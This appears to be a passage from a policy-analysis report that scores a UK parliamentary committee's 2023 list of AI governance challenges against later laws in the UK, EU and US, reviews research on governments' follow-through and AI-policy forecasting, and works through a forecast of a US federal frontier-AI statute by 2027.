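| 1. Bias | 1 | 3R | UK guidance only; Illinois has a statute, but the CFPB dropped its credit rule |
| 2. Privacy | 2 | 3R | A UK order against scanning employees' faces; an EU ban on face scraping, but a court annulled Italy's fine on OpenAI |
| 3. Misrepresentation | 3 | 3R | The UK's Online Safety Act; EU labelling duties, but US courts struck down election laws |
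| 4. Access to data | 1 | 2 | A planned UK data library; a US judge ordered Google to share some search data with competitors |
| 5. Access to compute | 1 | 1 | Governments paid for public supercomputers but put no duty on owners of private ones |
| 6. Black box | 1 | 2 | UK guidance; Hamburg's privacy regulator fined a finance company for not explaining automated refusals |
| 7. Open source | 1 | 3 | Principles from the UK's competition authority; the EU's AI Act exempts many open models from some duties |
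| 8. Copyright | 1 | 3 | UK ministers had to report on the subject; developers in the EU must summarise their training data |
| 9. Liability | 0 | 3 | Most of the UK's act on self-driving cars is not in force; California bars the defence that an AI acted on its own |
| 10. Employment | 1 | 1 | Training schemes, and a US proposal on notice of layoffs that Congress has not passed |
| 11. International coordination | 1 | 1 | Declarations and voluntary codes; a 2024 treaty binds only the states that ratify it |
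| 12. Existential | 1 | 3 | The UK tests models by agreement with developers; the EU and California regulate the largest models |

Neither of the UK hits shows much foresight. In February 2024 the privacy regulator ordered Serco Leisure, which runs leisure centres, to stop using facial recognition and fingerprints to check employees' attendance, relying on data protection law that had applied since 2018. The Online Safety Act had been before Parliament since 2022 and passed eight weeks after the committee reported. Its offences of sharing fake intimate images and knowingly sending harmful falsehoods took effect in January 2024. The committee had written about elections, reputations and bank fraud, not sexual images, so a strict coder might count only the falsehoods offence.

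Several other scores could reasonably be reversed. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 changed UK law on automated decisions, but the table doesn't count it as a hit for the black box challenge because the act mainly allows companies to make more of these decisions, while keeping people's right to contest them. The Google ruling concerns search data, which is only part of what the committee meant by access to data. The EU's rules on open models are an exemption, and it is debatable whether an exemption counts as action on a risk.

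### Hits, false alarms and misses

UK law later addressed two of the committee's 12 priorities (17%). Nine (75%) were addressed by law in at least one major jurisdiction, and the three that were not are compute, employment and international coordination.

If action in any major jurisdiction counts, a stricter coder could reject the hits for data, open source and liability and arrive at 6 out of 12. A more generous coder could reach 11 by adding compute, because a 2024 EU regulation opened public supercomputers to AI start-ups, and coordination, because of the treaty. The equivalent range for UK law is about 1 to 4, so the score depends more on the choice of jurisdiction than on who does the coding.

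Twelve items are also too few to estimate the hit rate precisely. If they were a random sample of the concerns such a committee might list, the exact 95% confidence interval for the true hit rate would be 2% to 48% for UK law and 43% to 95% for any major jurisdiction. The real uncertainty is larger because the items are not independent. The EU's AI Act contributes to five of the nine hits, although four of those five would still count as hits based on American laws and cases alone.

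The 75% is less impressive than it looks because about 80 legislatures, counting those of the US states and the EU's member states, could have produced a hit. If each had an independent 2% chance of passing a law on a given concern within the period, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.98⁸⁰, or about 80%. A list of randomly chosen AI topics might have scored nearly as well. UK law is the fairer test, since the committee was advising British ministers.

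The committee also missed at least two subjects that led to binding action. Laws in force in New York and California now cover companion chatbots, and the FTC and the SEC pursued false claims about AI under old statutes. With those two misses, the list included 9 of the 11 subjects on which some major jurisdiction acted. That share depends on how finely one divides the subjects, and it falls to 9 of 12 if sexual deepfakes count separately from misrepresentation. The misses are harder to count for the UK, where recent statutes on crime and online harm cover some uses of AI without being mainly about AI.

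### A simpler rule for comparison

A forecaster in August 2023 could have ignored the committee's judgement and asked only whether an authority or a copyright owner could bring a case on each concern without new legislation. The answer was yes for seven: bias, privacy, misrepresentation, black box, copyright, and access to data and access to compute (both through competition law). It was no for open source, liability, employment, international coordination and the existential challenge.

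The next table compares three rules. The first treats the list as a forecast that all twelve concerns would lead to binding action.

| Rule | Correct under UK law | Correct in any major jurisdiction |
|---|---|---|
| Every listed concern leads to binding action | 2 of 12 | 9 of 12 |
| Only concerns that an existing statute covers do | 7 of 12 | 8 of 12 |
| None does | 10 of 12 | 3 of 12 |

For UK law, the forecast that nothing would happen did better than the other two. The statute rule did better than the list, but mostly because it predicted fewer events. Both UK hits were among the seven concerns that existing law covered. If the two hits were placed at random among the twelve concerns, both would fall in that group about a third of the time (21 of 66 possible pairs), so this is weak evidence for the rule.

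Across all the jurisdictions, the rule and the list score almost the same. The rule wrongly predicted action on compute and no action on open source, liability and the existential challenge. On the last three, legislators wrote new law because existing law did not cover the problem. A forecaster who relied on existing statutes would have done well on privacy and copyright but missed the laws on the largest models.

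### How a score can mislead

Some categories are so broad that a forecast could hardly fail. Almost any summit, for example, could count as progress on "international coordination". The meaning of an item can also change. In its final report, which UK Parliament published on 28 May 2024, the committee wrote that all twelve challenges "still apply", but it had changed its mind about several. It now doubted that a global regime for AI was realistic or even desirable. It also advised accepting that some models will remain unexplainable and testing their outputs instead. The codes above follow the August 2023 definitions, because scoring the list against the 2024 wording would test a different forecast.

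Hindsight is harder to remove. A coder who knows that sexual deepfakes became a major subject of legislation will tend to read them into the committee's words about misrepresentation. The best remedy would be for people who do not know the outcomes to write the criteria, but that is hardly possible for events this well known.

Using a language model to do the scoring would not solve the problem either, since the model may also have learned what happened. In *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) warn that commercial models' scores for AI legislation vary with the prompt and the model. They also argue that every scoring scheme involves value choices about what to measure and how to weight it, and that an analyst can at best make those choices visible. The main value choice here is to score a statute higher than an enforcement action. Someone whom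 a regulator has protected from a particular company might reasonably reverse that order.

A simpler error is to treat a law as binding when it has passed but not taken effect. *AI Governance Handbook* (Abdullahi, 2026), released on 11 May, listed Colorado among the states that had enacted binding AI laws. Three days later, the governor signed an act replacing the state's 2024 law, which had never taken effect. In April, the law firm Simmons & Simmons had already reported in its digest *AI View* (2026) that he supported a narrower version.

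The cut-off date also matters, because several relevant laws take effect within a month of the scoring period's end on 6 December 2026. The EU's revised product liability directive, which covers software, applies to products sold from 9 December. Colorado's and California's rules on automated decisions begin on 1 January 2027, as does New York's law on the largest models. Counting these laws would not turn any hit into a false alarm or the reverse, because other laws or cases had already settled the items concerned. But a scorecard limited to Colorado or New York would look quite different if the period ended a month later.

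### What large collections of documents show

Twelve items from one committee are a tiny sample, so it makes sense to look at larger collections. The largest is AGORA, an archive of AI laws, standards and similar documents. *Introducing the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA)* describes the archive, which Arnold, Schiff and colleagues set up at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) with a team at Purdue University. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) have used a language model to classify AGORA's documents by which of 24 kinds of AI risk they cover.

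The project began with a pilot on more than 950 documents. According to CSET, the team compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents, then chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 to classify the rest. Six documents is a small sample for judging whether nearly a thousand classifications are reliable. The collection had passed 1,000 documents by the April update, the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026).

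In the update, the five risks covered by the most documents were security weaknesses in AI systems, governance failure, lack of capability or robustness, loss of privacy, and lack of transparency. The fewest documents covered AI welfare, risks from many AI agents interacting, the devaluation of human work and culture, the concentration of power, and environmental harm. The MIT AI Risk Initiative suggests that the well-covered risks fit established regulatory concepts, which is consistent with the statute rule's modest success.

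The team acknowledges that most of the documents are American and in English, and that most of those are federal, so the results cannot be generalized to the whole world. It also reports that the model tended to count documents as covering a risk when they only used the language of governance. The MIT AI Risk Initiative says a systematic validation study is still under way.

*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) covers 684 federal documents from the collection whose last major activity fell between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. It defines breadth as the share of documents that mention a risk, and depth as the share of those that describe specific measures in some detail. On its three-point scale, a brief mention scores 2 and a clear account of procedures, typically a paragraph or more, scores 3.

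Most mentions were brief. For every risk, fewer than half of the documents that mentioned it reached the higher score. Hung and colleagues think officials may have kept some mentions brief to stay flexible, but that they may also have acknowledged some risks only symbolically, without writing anything enforceable about them.

Reports by state AI committees are more like the early lists. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) found that 31 American states had set up a committee or task force on AI and that 18 had published a report, nearly all between 2023 and 2025. The study recorded every risk mentioned in each report, however briefly, and compared the results with 65 research documents about AI risk. The table combines these figures with the federal ones, using the same MIT categories.

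| Risk | Federal documents mentioning it (of 684) | Of those, with detailed coverage | State reports (of 18) | Research documents (of 65) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair discrimination | 87 (13%) | 37 | 61% | 63% |
| Loss of privacy | 184 (27%) | 48 | 44% | 59% |
| Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale | 130 (19%) | 50 | 50% | 51% |
| Lack of transparency | 163 (24%) | 72 | 50% | 33% |
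| Overreliance and unsafe use | 82 (12%) | 24 | 27% | 32% |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 (5%) | 7 | 44% | 41% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 123 (18%) | 40 | 11% | 25% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 (6%) | 10 | 0% | 48% |

The contrast is sharpest in the last row. None of the 18 state reports mentioned the risk that an AI system might pursue goals in conflict with human ones, although almost half of the research documents did. The state reports therefore did not anticipate later legislation on advanced-AI risk. California and Illinois were among the 18, and both states have since passed laws on the largest models. California's law, in force since January 2026, includes a model's escape from its developer's control among the catastrophic risks that companies must address. The reverse happened with discrimination, which appeared in 11 of the 18 reports, including Colorado's. Colorado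 dropped its duty to prevent discrimination before the duty took effect.

Migineishvili and colleagues also found that the reports discussed AI's benefits in more depth than its risks. Illinois's report, for example, compared generative AI with electricity and the internal combustion engine. Many recommendations amounted to more study or another committee. Officials who wrote in these terms may have been less interested in restrictions. But the paper cites earlier research which found that states with AI committees were more likely to pass consumer-protection laws on AI. Legislators who already wanted such laws may have set up the committees, so the reports may not have caused the laws to pass.

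Document counts are poor evidence of effects. Hung and colleagues give a narrow clause in a spending bill the same weight as a major executive order, and their 684 documents include revoked orders and proposals that never became law. The archive also leaves out most general laws. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the Civil Rights Act do not mention AI, yet they were the basis of the federal agencies' pledge on discrimination. That is probably one reason only 13% of federal documents mention discrimination, although it was the agencies' leading concern.

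The categories can also obscure the outcome by combining different subjects. MIT's category for fraud and manipulation includes plagiarism, impersonation for money, and humiliating or sexual imagery. Hung and colleagues counted 160 federal documents in it, but a forecaster could not infer from that count that Congress would pass a law on sexual imagery and not one on plagiarism.

The choice of documents can reverse the ranking of risks. *Most AI governance doesn't govern*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, scored 21 governance instruments from 0 to 3 on how well they handled particular risks. Alignment and control had the highest average, 1.04, and economic risks the lowest, 0.30. The federal documents, by contrast, rarely mention AI systems pursuing their own goals. The only finding in common is that economic risks get little attention.

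### How older lists have fared

Political scientists have used much larger samples to test whether governments act on their stated priorities in other subjects, and British throne speeches are the closest comparison. In *Keeping party programmes on track*, Bevan, John and Jennings (2011) sorted the speeches and acts of Parliament from 1911 to 2008 into the same policy topics and found that the speeches' priorities carried over into legislation. The link grew stronger over time under Conservative governments and weaker under Labour and other governments.

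Britain's parties are disciplined and its upper house can do little to stop a government's bills, so a government's stated priorities should be a good guide to what it does. Bevan and colleagues still list many things that can keep a government from acting on its priorities, including public opinion, unexpected events and rebellions within the governing party.

Individual bills that a government announces tend to become law. New Statesman (2016) checked the 2015 Queen's Speech a year later and found that most of its bills had become law, some in altered form. One speech is weak evidence, but a government with a majority controls the parliamentary timetable and rarely announces a bill it expects to lose.

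In *The Agenda of British Government*, Jennings, Bevan and John separate the general statements of concern in these speeches from the legislative programme, which sets out particular bills. The Institute for Government counted 40 bills in the King's Speech of July 2024 and its accompanying memorandum, the most since 2005. None of them was for the speech's promise on the most powerful AI models, which had still not led to a bill by the end of 2025. The list of bills was therefore a better forecast than the promise. It is not a perfect guide, because governments can introduce bills that were not in the speech.

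Election pledges supply the largest sample. *The Fulfillment of Parties' Election Pledges* (Thomson, Royed and colleagues, 2016) covers 18,743 pledges from 54 election campaigns in 12 countries, and the published version covers more than 20,000 from 57 campaigns. The researchers counted only pledges specific enough to check whether they were kept. Parties that entered government kept a high proportion of their pledges, much higher than parties that stayed in opposition. Parties that governed alone did best, even without a majority in the legislature. In a coalition, a pledge was more likely to be kept if the party held the prime ministership or if a partner had promised something similar.

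*Party Mandates and Democracy*, by Naurin, Royed and Thomson, concludes that governments in most countries act on a majority of pledges most of the time. Yet in 31 of 33 countries in an international survey that Thomson and colleagues cite, more people disagreed than agreed that members of parliament try to keep their promises. The share of pledges kept varies widely. According to *Expanding retrospective voting to pledges*, the British Conservatives kept more than 90% of their pledges between 1987 and 1992. Austria's Freedom Party, which governed in coalition with the conservative People's Party, had 24% of its pledges enacted between 1999 and 2002.

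The nearest American equivalent is the Unified Agenda, a list of planned regulations that federal agencies publish twice a year. In a 2009 report for Congress, Curtis Copeland of the Congressional Research Service examined the significant rules that agencies had proposed in 2008. About three-quarters had appeared beforehand among the agenda's planned proposals, and about a quarter had not. The share of agenda entries that become final rules is probably lower than three-quarters, because agencies carry some entries over for years and withdraw others.

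### Did the AI lists do better or worse?

On the fairest comparison, the committee's list did much worse than election pledges. Two of its twelve challenges led to binding action in UK law within three years and three months, while governing parties usually keep most of their promises. Part of the gap is unrelated to AI. A select committee can't introduce a government bill, so its position is closer to that of an opposition party, which also sees fewer of its proposals become law. The committee's list also mostly described problems, whereas a pledge names a remedy.

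A few early British proposals were specific enough to check: the white paper's statutory duty on regulators, the voluntary code on copyright and the committee's AI bill. None of them came about. Three cases chosen with knowledge of the outcome can't give a reliable success rate, but their record is no better than the overall score.

The 75% for any major jurisdiction is close to the rate at which governments keep their pledges, but the two figures measure different things. Thomson and colleagues checked whether one government kept its own promise during one term, while the AI score measures whether any of about 80 legislatures, or the regulators and courts alongside them, did anything binding about a broad subject.

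Of the fourteen documents, only the EU's drafts of the AI Act were attached to a bill already moving through the legislature. The European Parliament's proposed ban on scraping faces and its proposed duty to summarise training data both became law. Its ban on emotion recognition survived for workplaces and schools but not for policing and borders, and its plan to treat the largest platforms' recommendation algorithms as high-risk was dropped. New Statesman found a roughly similar pattern in the bills of 2015, most of which became law, some with changes. The American agencies' joint statement, which had no bill behind it, fared much worse.

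## What does this record say about future attention to advanced-AI risk?

Officials will very probably keep working on advanced-AI risk for the next few years, because the EU and California already have laws on it and New York's takes effect in January 2027. The chance that a US federal law will bind frontier developers by the end of 2027 is much lower, perhaps one in five. Both judgements are based on a few cases, and research on forecasting AI policy has barely begun.

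### Why some concerns lasted

The cases suggest five factors that might decide whether a concern lasts: an existing statute, victims the public can identify, support in both parties, organised opposition, and a change of government. The US federal government is the best place to compare these factors because the change of president in January 2025 affected every concern there, so it cannot by itself explain why some survived and others did not.

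| Concern (US federal level) | Existing statute | Identifiable victims | Support in both parties | Organised opposition | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic discrimination | Yes | Rarely | No | Strong | Lapsed |
| False claims about AI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Weak | Persisted |
| Disinformation | Only for robocalls | Rarely | No | Strong | Mostly lapsed |
| Sexual deepfakes | No | Yes | Yes | Weak | New statute |
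| Companion chatbots | Only a power to study firms | Yes | Mostly, for minors | Moderate | FTC inquiry, no statute |
| Predictive software in finance | No | No | No | Strong | Lapsed |
| Advanced-AI risk | Only borrowed powers | No | Partly | Strong but divided | Voluntary testing, no statute |

Bipartisan support matches the outcomes best. The three concerns that had it led to a statute, continuing cases or an inquiry, and the three that lacked it lapsed. Whether a statute already existed was a poor guide to the outcomes, since agencies dropped algorithmic discrimination even though they had a statute to enforce, and Congress acted on sexual deepfakes when there was none.

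The match with party support is partly circular, because anyone coding the table in 2026 knows which concerns the new administration dropped and may assume the parties already disagreed about them in 2023. But some of the disagreement was visible before then. Justice Scalia questioned disparate impact in 2009, and Republicans complained about federal work on misinformation soon after the 2020 election.

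### How advanced-AI risk compares

Officials in Brussels and California now have the statutes they lacked in 2023, so to act they need only a case, such as a company that reports an incident late. US presidents have instead relied on older powers over defence production and exports, which they can start or stop using quickly.

The public still cannot name any victims of advanced-AI risk, and this seems to affect governments well beyond the United States. In *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, Iluobe and Selvan (2026) read 35 speeches, press releases and statements by ten African governments and the African Union, as well as national AI strategies. When officials discussed safety, they talked overwhelmingly about near-term harms such as disinformation, bias, loss of privacy and lost jobs, and paid little attention to the concentration of power or the risks of increasingly capable models.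 Iluobe and Selvan suggest that near-term harms are easier to see and often affect politicians directly, for example through deepfakes. Their sample is small, and they offer other explanations, including scarce resources and the influence of technology firms.

Legislators can act without visible victims, as the EU, California and New York did when they passed laws on the largest models. But those laws mostly required what companies had already promised to do, and legislators may need victims before they pass laws that would cost the industry much more.

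Bipartisan support for addressing advanced-AI risk is fragile. The FRONTIER Act has three sponsors from each party, and an October Reuters poll found that most US voters thought the Trump administration and Congress were not taking AI's risks seriously enough, according to *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026), a Reuters report reprinted by AsiaOne. After the midterms, advanced-AI risk could become an issue associated with Democrats, as disinformation did.

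Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, argues that the size of the Democratic victory makes compromise less necessary. He expects a bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act, with mandatory testing and approval of the most powerful models, to pass in the first few months of 2027. On the morning after the election he estimated that Democrats might hold 56 Senate seats and as many as 261 House seats. Most Senate bills need 60 votes to end debate, so Democrats would need four Republicans. Overriding a veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, so even if every Democrat voted in favour, they would need eleven Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives. The president's position therefore matters much more than the size of the Democratic majority.

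Attention is easier to predict than new laws, because a committee can hold a hearing without the president's agreement. AsiaOne reports that Democrats plan to use their committees to compel testimony from industry leaders. In October, Democratic committee leaders had already asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and SpaceX to describe their security practices and report cases in which their AI tools acted against the designers' intentions. Federal attention to advanced-AI risk will almost certainly increase in 2027, whether or not a bill passes.

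Organised opposition has more often weakened laws on advanced AI than prevented them. AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* attributes the 2024 veto of SB 1047 to industry lobbying and pressure from national Democratic leaders. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes SB 53, signed a year later, as the result of a long rethink after that veto. SB 53 was narrower, and Anthropic endorsed it. The industry's political spending looks less intimidating than it did. Hashim notes that Leading the Future, an industry-backed campaign group, lost the only competitive race it entered in November, while groups that favour safety rules did well.

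### How predictable are AI bills?

Le, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs*, tested whether language models could predict which AI bills would be adopted. They used 99 bills from the US Congress and other jurisdictions, of which 38 had been adopted and 61 had failed.

They scored each method by its balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of adopted bills it predicted correctly and the share of failed bills it predicted correctly. A method that always predicts failure gets 61 of the 99 bills right, or 62%, but its balanced accuracy is 0.50, the same as guessing, because it gets every adoption wrong. A method could score 0.86 by getting 33 of the 38 adoptions and 52 of the 61 failures right.

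| Method | Balanced accuracy | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Check only whether the bill is US federal | 0.86 | Cannot tell one federal bill from another |
| Give a model the text of the bill | 0.80 | Worse than the simple rule |
| Give it the text and dated earlier events | 0.89 | 64% of the bills had no recorded events |
| Have several AI agents discuss the bill | 0.96 | Models trained after 64% of the bills |

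A bill's jurisdiction was more useful to forecasters than its contents. Jurisdiction also affected the score of the Commons committee's list, which was 17% or 75% depending on whose laws counted.

Adding earlier events raised the simple rule's score by only 0.03, and even this gain is doubtful. The team checked quotations describing such events for 50 bills, and 289 of 320 matched their sources. But 229 of the events came from analyses published after the bill's date, and an analyst who already knows that a bill passed may pick out the events that seem to explain it.

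The highest score is the least trustworthy because models trained after a bill's date may have recalled its outcome from their training data instead of forecasting it. Le and colleagues also say they can't treat the passage scores as a fully controlled test because their records of which models and bills they used are incomplete.

These results are also hard to apply to Congress, which passes a far smaller share of bills than the 38% adopted in the sample. Le and colleagues searched the titles of almost 83,000 bills from the six Congresses since 2015 and found 558 about AI, of which 14 (2.5%) became law. Suppose a method correctly identifies 89% of the bills that will pass and 89% of those that will fail. Out of 1,000 AI bills in Congress, about 25 would pass, and the method would pick out 22 of them. It would also wrongly pick out 107 of the 975 that fail, so only about one in six of the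 bills it picked would become law.

### Public attention and the pace of regulation

A time-series analysis from 2026 compared news coverage of AI, Google searches and a hand-coded list of regulatory events between 2015 and 2025. Regulatory events rose from 0.15 a month, or about one every seven months, before ChatGPT's release to 1.00 a month after it. News coverage of AI was most favourable after the release, which counts against the idea that governments act mainly because of alarming news.

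Search interest predicted regulation better than the amount of news coverage, which added nothing to the prediction once the analysis accounted for searches. Searches also helped predict more favourable coverage (p = 0.006), but favourable coverage did not help predict searches (p = 0.905). A p-value is the chance of a result at least as strong as the one observed if the two things were unrelated, so the first link is probably real and there is no evidence for the second. Journalists seem to have followed public interest in AI more than they created it.

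The tests could not establish whether public attention causes regulation. New models, searches and laws may simply have risen together, and because they all rose after ChatGPT's release, their effects are very hard to separate. Some of the later regulation, including the EU's AI Act, had also started well before ChatGPT. A forecaster can therefore treat a jump in searches as a sign that officials are likely to take an interest, but not as evidence that a law will follow.

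### Does talk of catastrophe crowd out present harms?

Some critics say the extinction debate draws attention away from harms that AI already causes. If they are right, renewed interest in advanced-AI risk should predict less work on discrimination or privacy.

The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether attention to existential risk distracts people from current harms, using survey experiments that showed people news headlines about AI. *Anthropomorphism in the Age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people humanise AI, reports that messages about existential risk made participants more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about current harms. The review treats this as evidence against a simple form of distraction in individuals, but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. An agency with 50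 investigators has to choose which cases they work on, even though individuals can worry about both kinds of risk at once.

The critics' argument also depends on a causal claim. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) reconstructs one version, in which talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, which distracts from present harms. It offers a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT increased investment and faster development then increased fears of catastrophe. It also questions whether more hype would necessarily distract anyone, but concedes that technology executives could distract from current harms by resisting regulation while recommending that companies regulate themselves.

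The record since 2022 includes one fairly clear case of displacement, at the British AI Security Institute, which dropped bias but kept its work on weapons and cyber-attacks. In the US federal government, however, attention to discrimination and to advanced-AI risk rose together in 2023 and fell together in early 2025, whereas displacement would have made one rise as the other fell. A smaller displacement effect could still exist, because the change of president reduced attention to both and would have hidden it.

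### How forecasting platforms have done

Forecasting platforms collect probabilities from many people and publish the combined figure. The usual grade for such a forecast is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecast scores 0, a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25, and complete confidence in the wrong answer scores 1.

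In January 2025, 25 people on Metaculus' *Will the US pass a federal bill on AI regulation* gave a 65% chance that a federal AI bill would pass within the year. By 18 August the figure had fallen to 5%, according to Metaculus' *Will the community prediction be higher than 35.00% on 2025-08-29* (2025). President Trump had signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act in May, so the forecasters evidently did not think that law counted.

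RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation that substantively regulates* counted only laws that put binding requirements on AI systems or their development, and gave the TAKE IT DOWN Act as an example of a bill that would not qualify. The crowd's final forecast was 1%, and no such law passed.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
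| Federal AI bill before 2026 (Metaculus) | 65% in January 2025 | No, by RAND's similar standard | 0.42 |
| The same question | 5% in August 2025 | No, by RAND's similar standard | 0.003 |
| Substantive federal AI regulation before 2026 (RAND Forecasting Initiative) | 1% at the close | No | 0.0001 |
| California's SB 1047 enacted before October 2024 (Metaculus) | 1% at the close | No | 0.0001 |

The final forecasts look excellent because they were easy. Metaculus' *Will California Senate Bill 1047* (2024) closed on 30 September 2024, a day after Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, so its 118 forecasters could read the answer in the news. The January 2025 forecast is the only one in the table made nearly a year ahead, and it was badly wrong. As Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out, the share of questions a forecaster gets right depends on how difficult the questions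 are. A fair comparison of forecasters requires them to answer the same questions on the same day.

The veto of SB 1047 would also have been a poor guide to later AI policy in California. Manifold's *Will California pass an AI Safety bill in 2025?* resolved Yes in October 2025, days after Newsom signed SB 53.

Another question, open until 31 December 2026, is whether the United States will impose a new AI safety requirement by statute or executive order during the year. According to Manifold's *[ACX 2026] Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute*, the requirement must apply because of a model's general capability, and privacy and copyright rules do not count. That market, which had only a few traders, stood at 37% in January. A larger Manifold market on the same question stood at 26% in May.

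In July, 820 Metaculus forecasters gave a 21% chance of Yes on *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order*. Users cited a "watered down" executive order as a reason to lower the estimate. The export-control directive that restricted Anthropic's models in June probably doesn't count, because it was neither a statute nor an executive order. A forecaster who correctly expected the government to restrict frontier models in 2026 could therefore still lose points for answering Yes.

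Published predictions outside the platforms have similar problems. State of AI's *Who Gets to Regulate AI in America?* reviews a prediction that Trump would issue an order to ban state AI laws and that the Supreme Court would find it unconstitutional. He signed an order against state laws within two months, but the courts have not settled whether it is constitutional. A forecast is hard to grade when it combines an action one person can take in a day with a ruling that takes years.

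Expert surveys have mostly not asked what legislators will do about AI risk. In *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024), 120 AI experts and 400 registered US voters rated the likelihood and impact of 18 risk scenarios. They also said how fast AI should develop and whether companies, governments or international institutions should manage its risks. Their answers show their fears and policy preferences, but not what they expected legislators to do.

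### A worked forecast for the end of 2027

Suppose someone is asked on 6 December 2026 whether a federal statute will require developers of frontier models to take safety measures, with at least one of those duties in force on 31 December 2027. Executive orders, voluntary agreements and state laws don't count. The numbers below are illustrative. Only the 2.5% comes from data, and the adjustments are judgements.

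Of 558 AI bills, 14 became law, a base rate of about 2.5% per bill. The question is whether any bill will pass, and five groups in Congress had competing proposals in 2026. If each had an independent 2.5% chance, the chance that at least one would pass is 1 − 0.975⁵, or about 12%. This figure is rough because the groups' chances are not independent, most of the 14 laws were probably not about safety, and the count misses AI provisions inside larger bills with other titles.

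The adjustments multiply the odds, which are the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. A 12% chance is odds of about 0.14. Multiplying the odds rather than the probability keeps the resulting probability below 100%.

| Step | Odds multiplied by | New odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate for five proposals | – | 0.135 | 12% |
| New majority wants AI rules, with some Republican sponsors | 4 | 0.54 | 35% |
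| President opposes mandatory rules and can veto | 0.5 | 0.27 | 21% |
| Only one year of the two-year Congress counts | 0.6 | 0.16 | 14% |
| More capable models, worried voters, possible crisis | 2 | 0.32 | 24% |

The veto could justify a much harsher adjustment than 0.5, but Trump has reasons to sign a bill that overrides state AI laws, an override his administration has wanted since 2025. Ed Mills, an analyst at the investment firm Raymond James, told Reuters that a crisis could create enough support to overcome the president's opposition and that Democrats could add AI rules to bills Congress has to pass every year. The adjustment for time accounts for Congress usually passing more of its laws in its second year.

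A law can pass without binding anyone for months, as happened in Colorado, so the forecast should allow for a delay. If there is an 80% chance that a law passed by the end of 2027 would have at least one duty in force by then, the final probability is 0.8 × 24%, or about 20%.

This result depends heavily on judgement. Doubling any one of the four multipliers raises it to 31%, and halving one lowers it to 11%. Laplace's rule of succession gives a similar figure. No such statute passed from 2023 to 2026, assuming none does in the last weeks of 2026. The rule adds one to the number of successes (zero) and two to the number of trials (four years), which gives 1/6, or 17%, for the next year.

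The forecaster can calculate the Brier score in early 2028. The next table compares the 20% forecast with the unadjusted 2.5% and with a 60% forecast that reflects Hashim's optimism.

| Forecast | Score if no law binds developers | Score if one does | Average score if one in five such events happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 0.001 | 0.95 | 0.19 |
| 20% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| 60% | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.32 |

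If no law binds developers, the 2.5% forecast will get the best score even if 20% was the better estimate, so one question cannot show which forecaster had better judgement. The last column shows that honest probabilities score best on average, but only over many questions.

### Objections

One objection is that much of the record results from a single change of government, so the forecaster cannot tell from it what a typical change of government does.

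That is correct, but it matters less for the end of 2027 than for later dates, because the same president will be in office and his past behaviour is directly relevant. Forecasts that run past January 2029, when a new president takes office, should be much less certain. In August 2025 Metaculus forecasters gave a 35% chance that a federal law, regulation or executive order would mandate safety checks for AI models before 20 January 2029. An estimate for the following year would also have to allow for a new president reversing those checks or introducing them on the first day.

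Another objection is that advanced-AI risk differs from bias or disinformation because it grows with capability. If models become more dangerous every year, base rates from 2023 to 2026 will understate future action. The White House's reaction to Mythos in 2026 partly supports this objection.

But capability also increased greatly between 2023 and 2025, while the federal government repealed its reporting rules. More capable models make more money, which gives companies more to lose from restrictions and officials more reason to compete with China. The multiplier of 2 in the worked forecast allows for growing danger, but the record provides little basis for choosing between 1 and 4.

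Published forecasts can also change the outcomes they predict. In a Lawfare podcast (2026), Deger Turan, who runs Metaculus, presented forecasting as "epistemic infrastructure" that could become a core part of effective governance. If officials use forecasts this way, a high probability of regulation might encourage a senator to introduce a bill, or lead companies to lobby harder against it. Investors already react to expected AI policy; AsiaOne reported that technology shares fell sharply two days after the midterms, partly because investors feared that the new Congress would slow AI development.

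The platforms themselves probably still have little effect, since their questions on AI law attract between a few dozen and several hundred people. Forecasters can reduce the problem by recording the date of each forecast and grading early forecasts separately from late ones. They can also ask conditional questions, such as how likely Congress is to pass a law if a model causes a disaster that kills more than 50 people. If officials acted on the answer and prevented the disaster, the platform would cancel the question without grading anyone.
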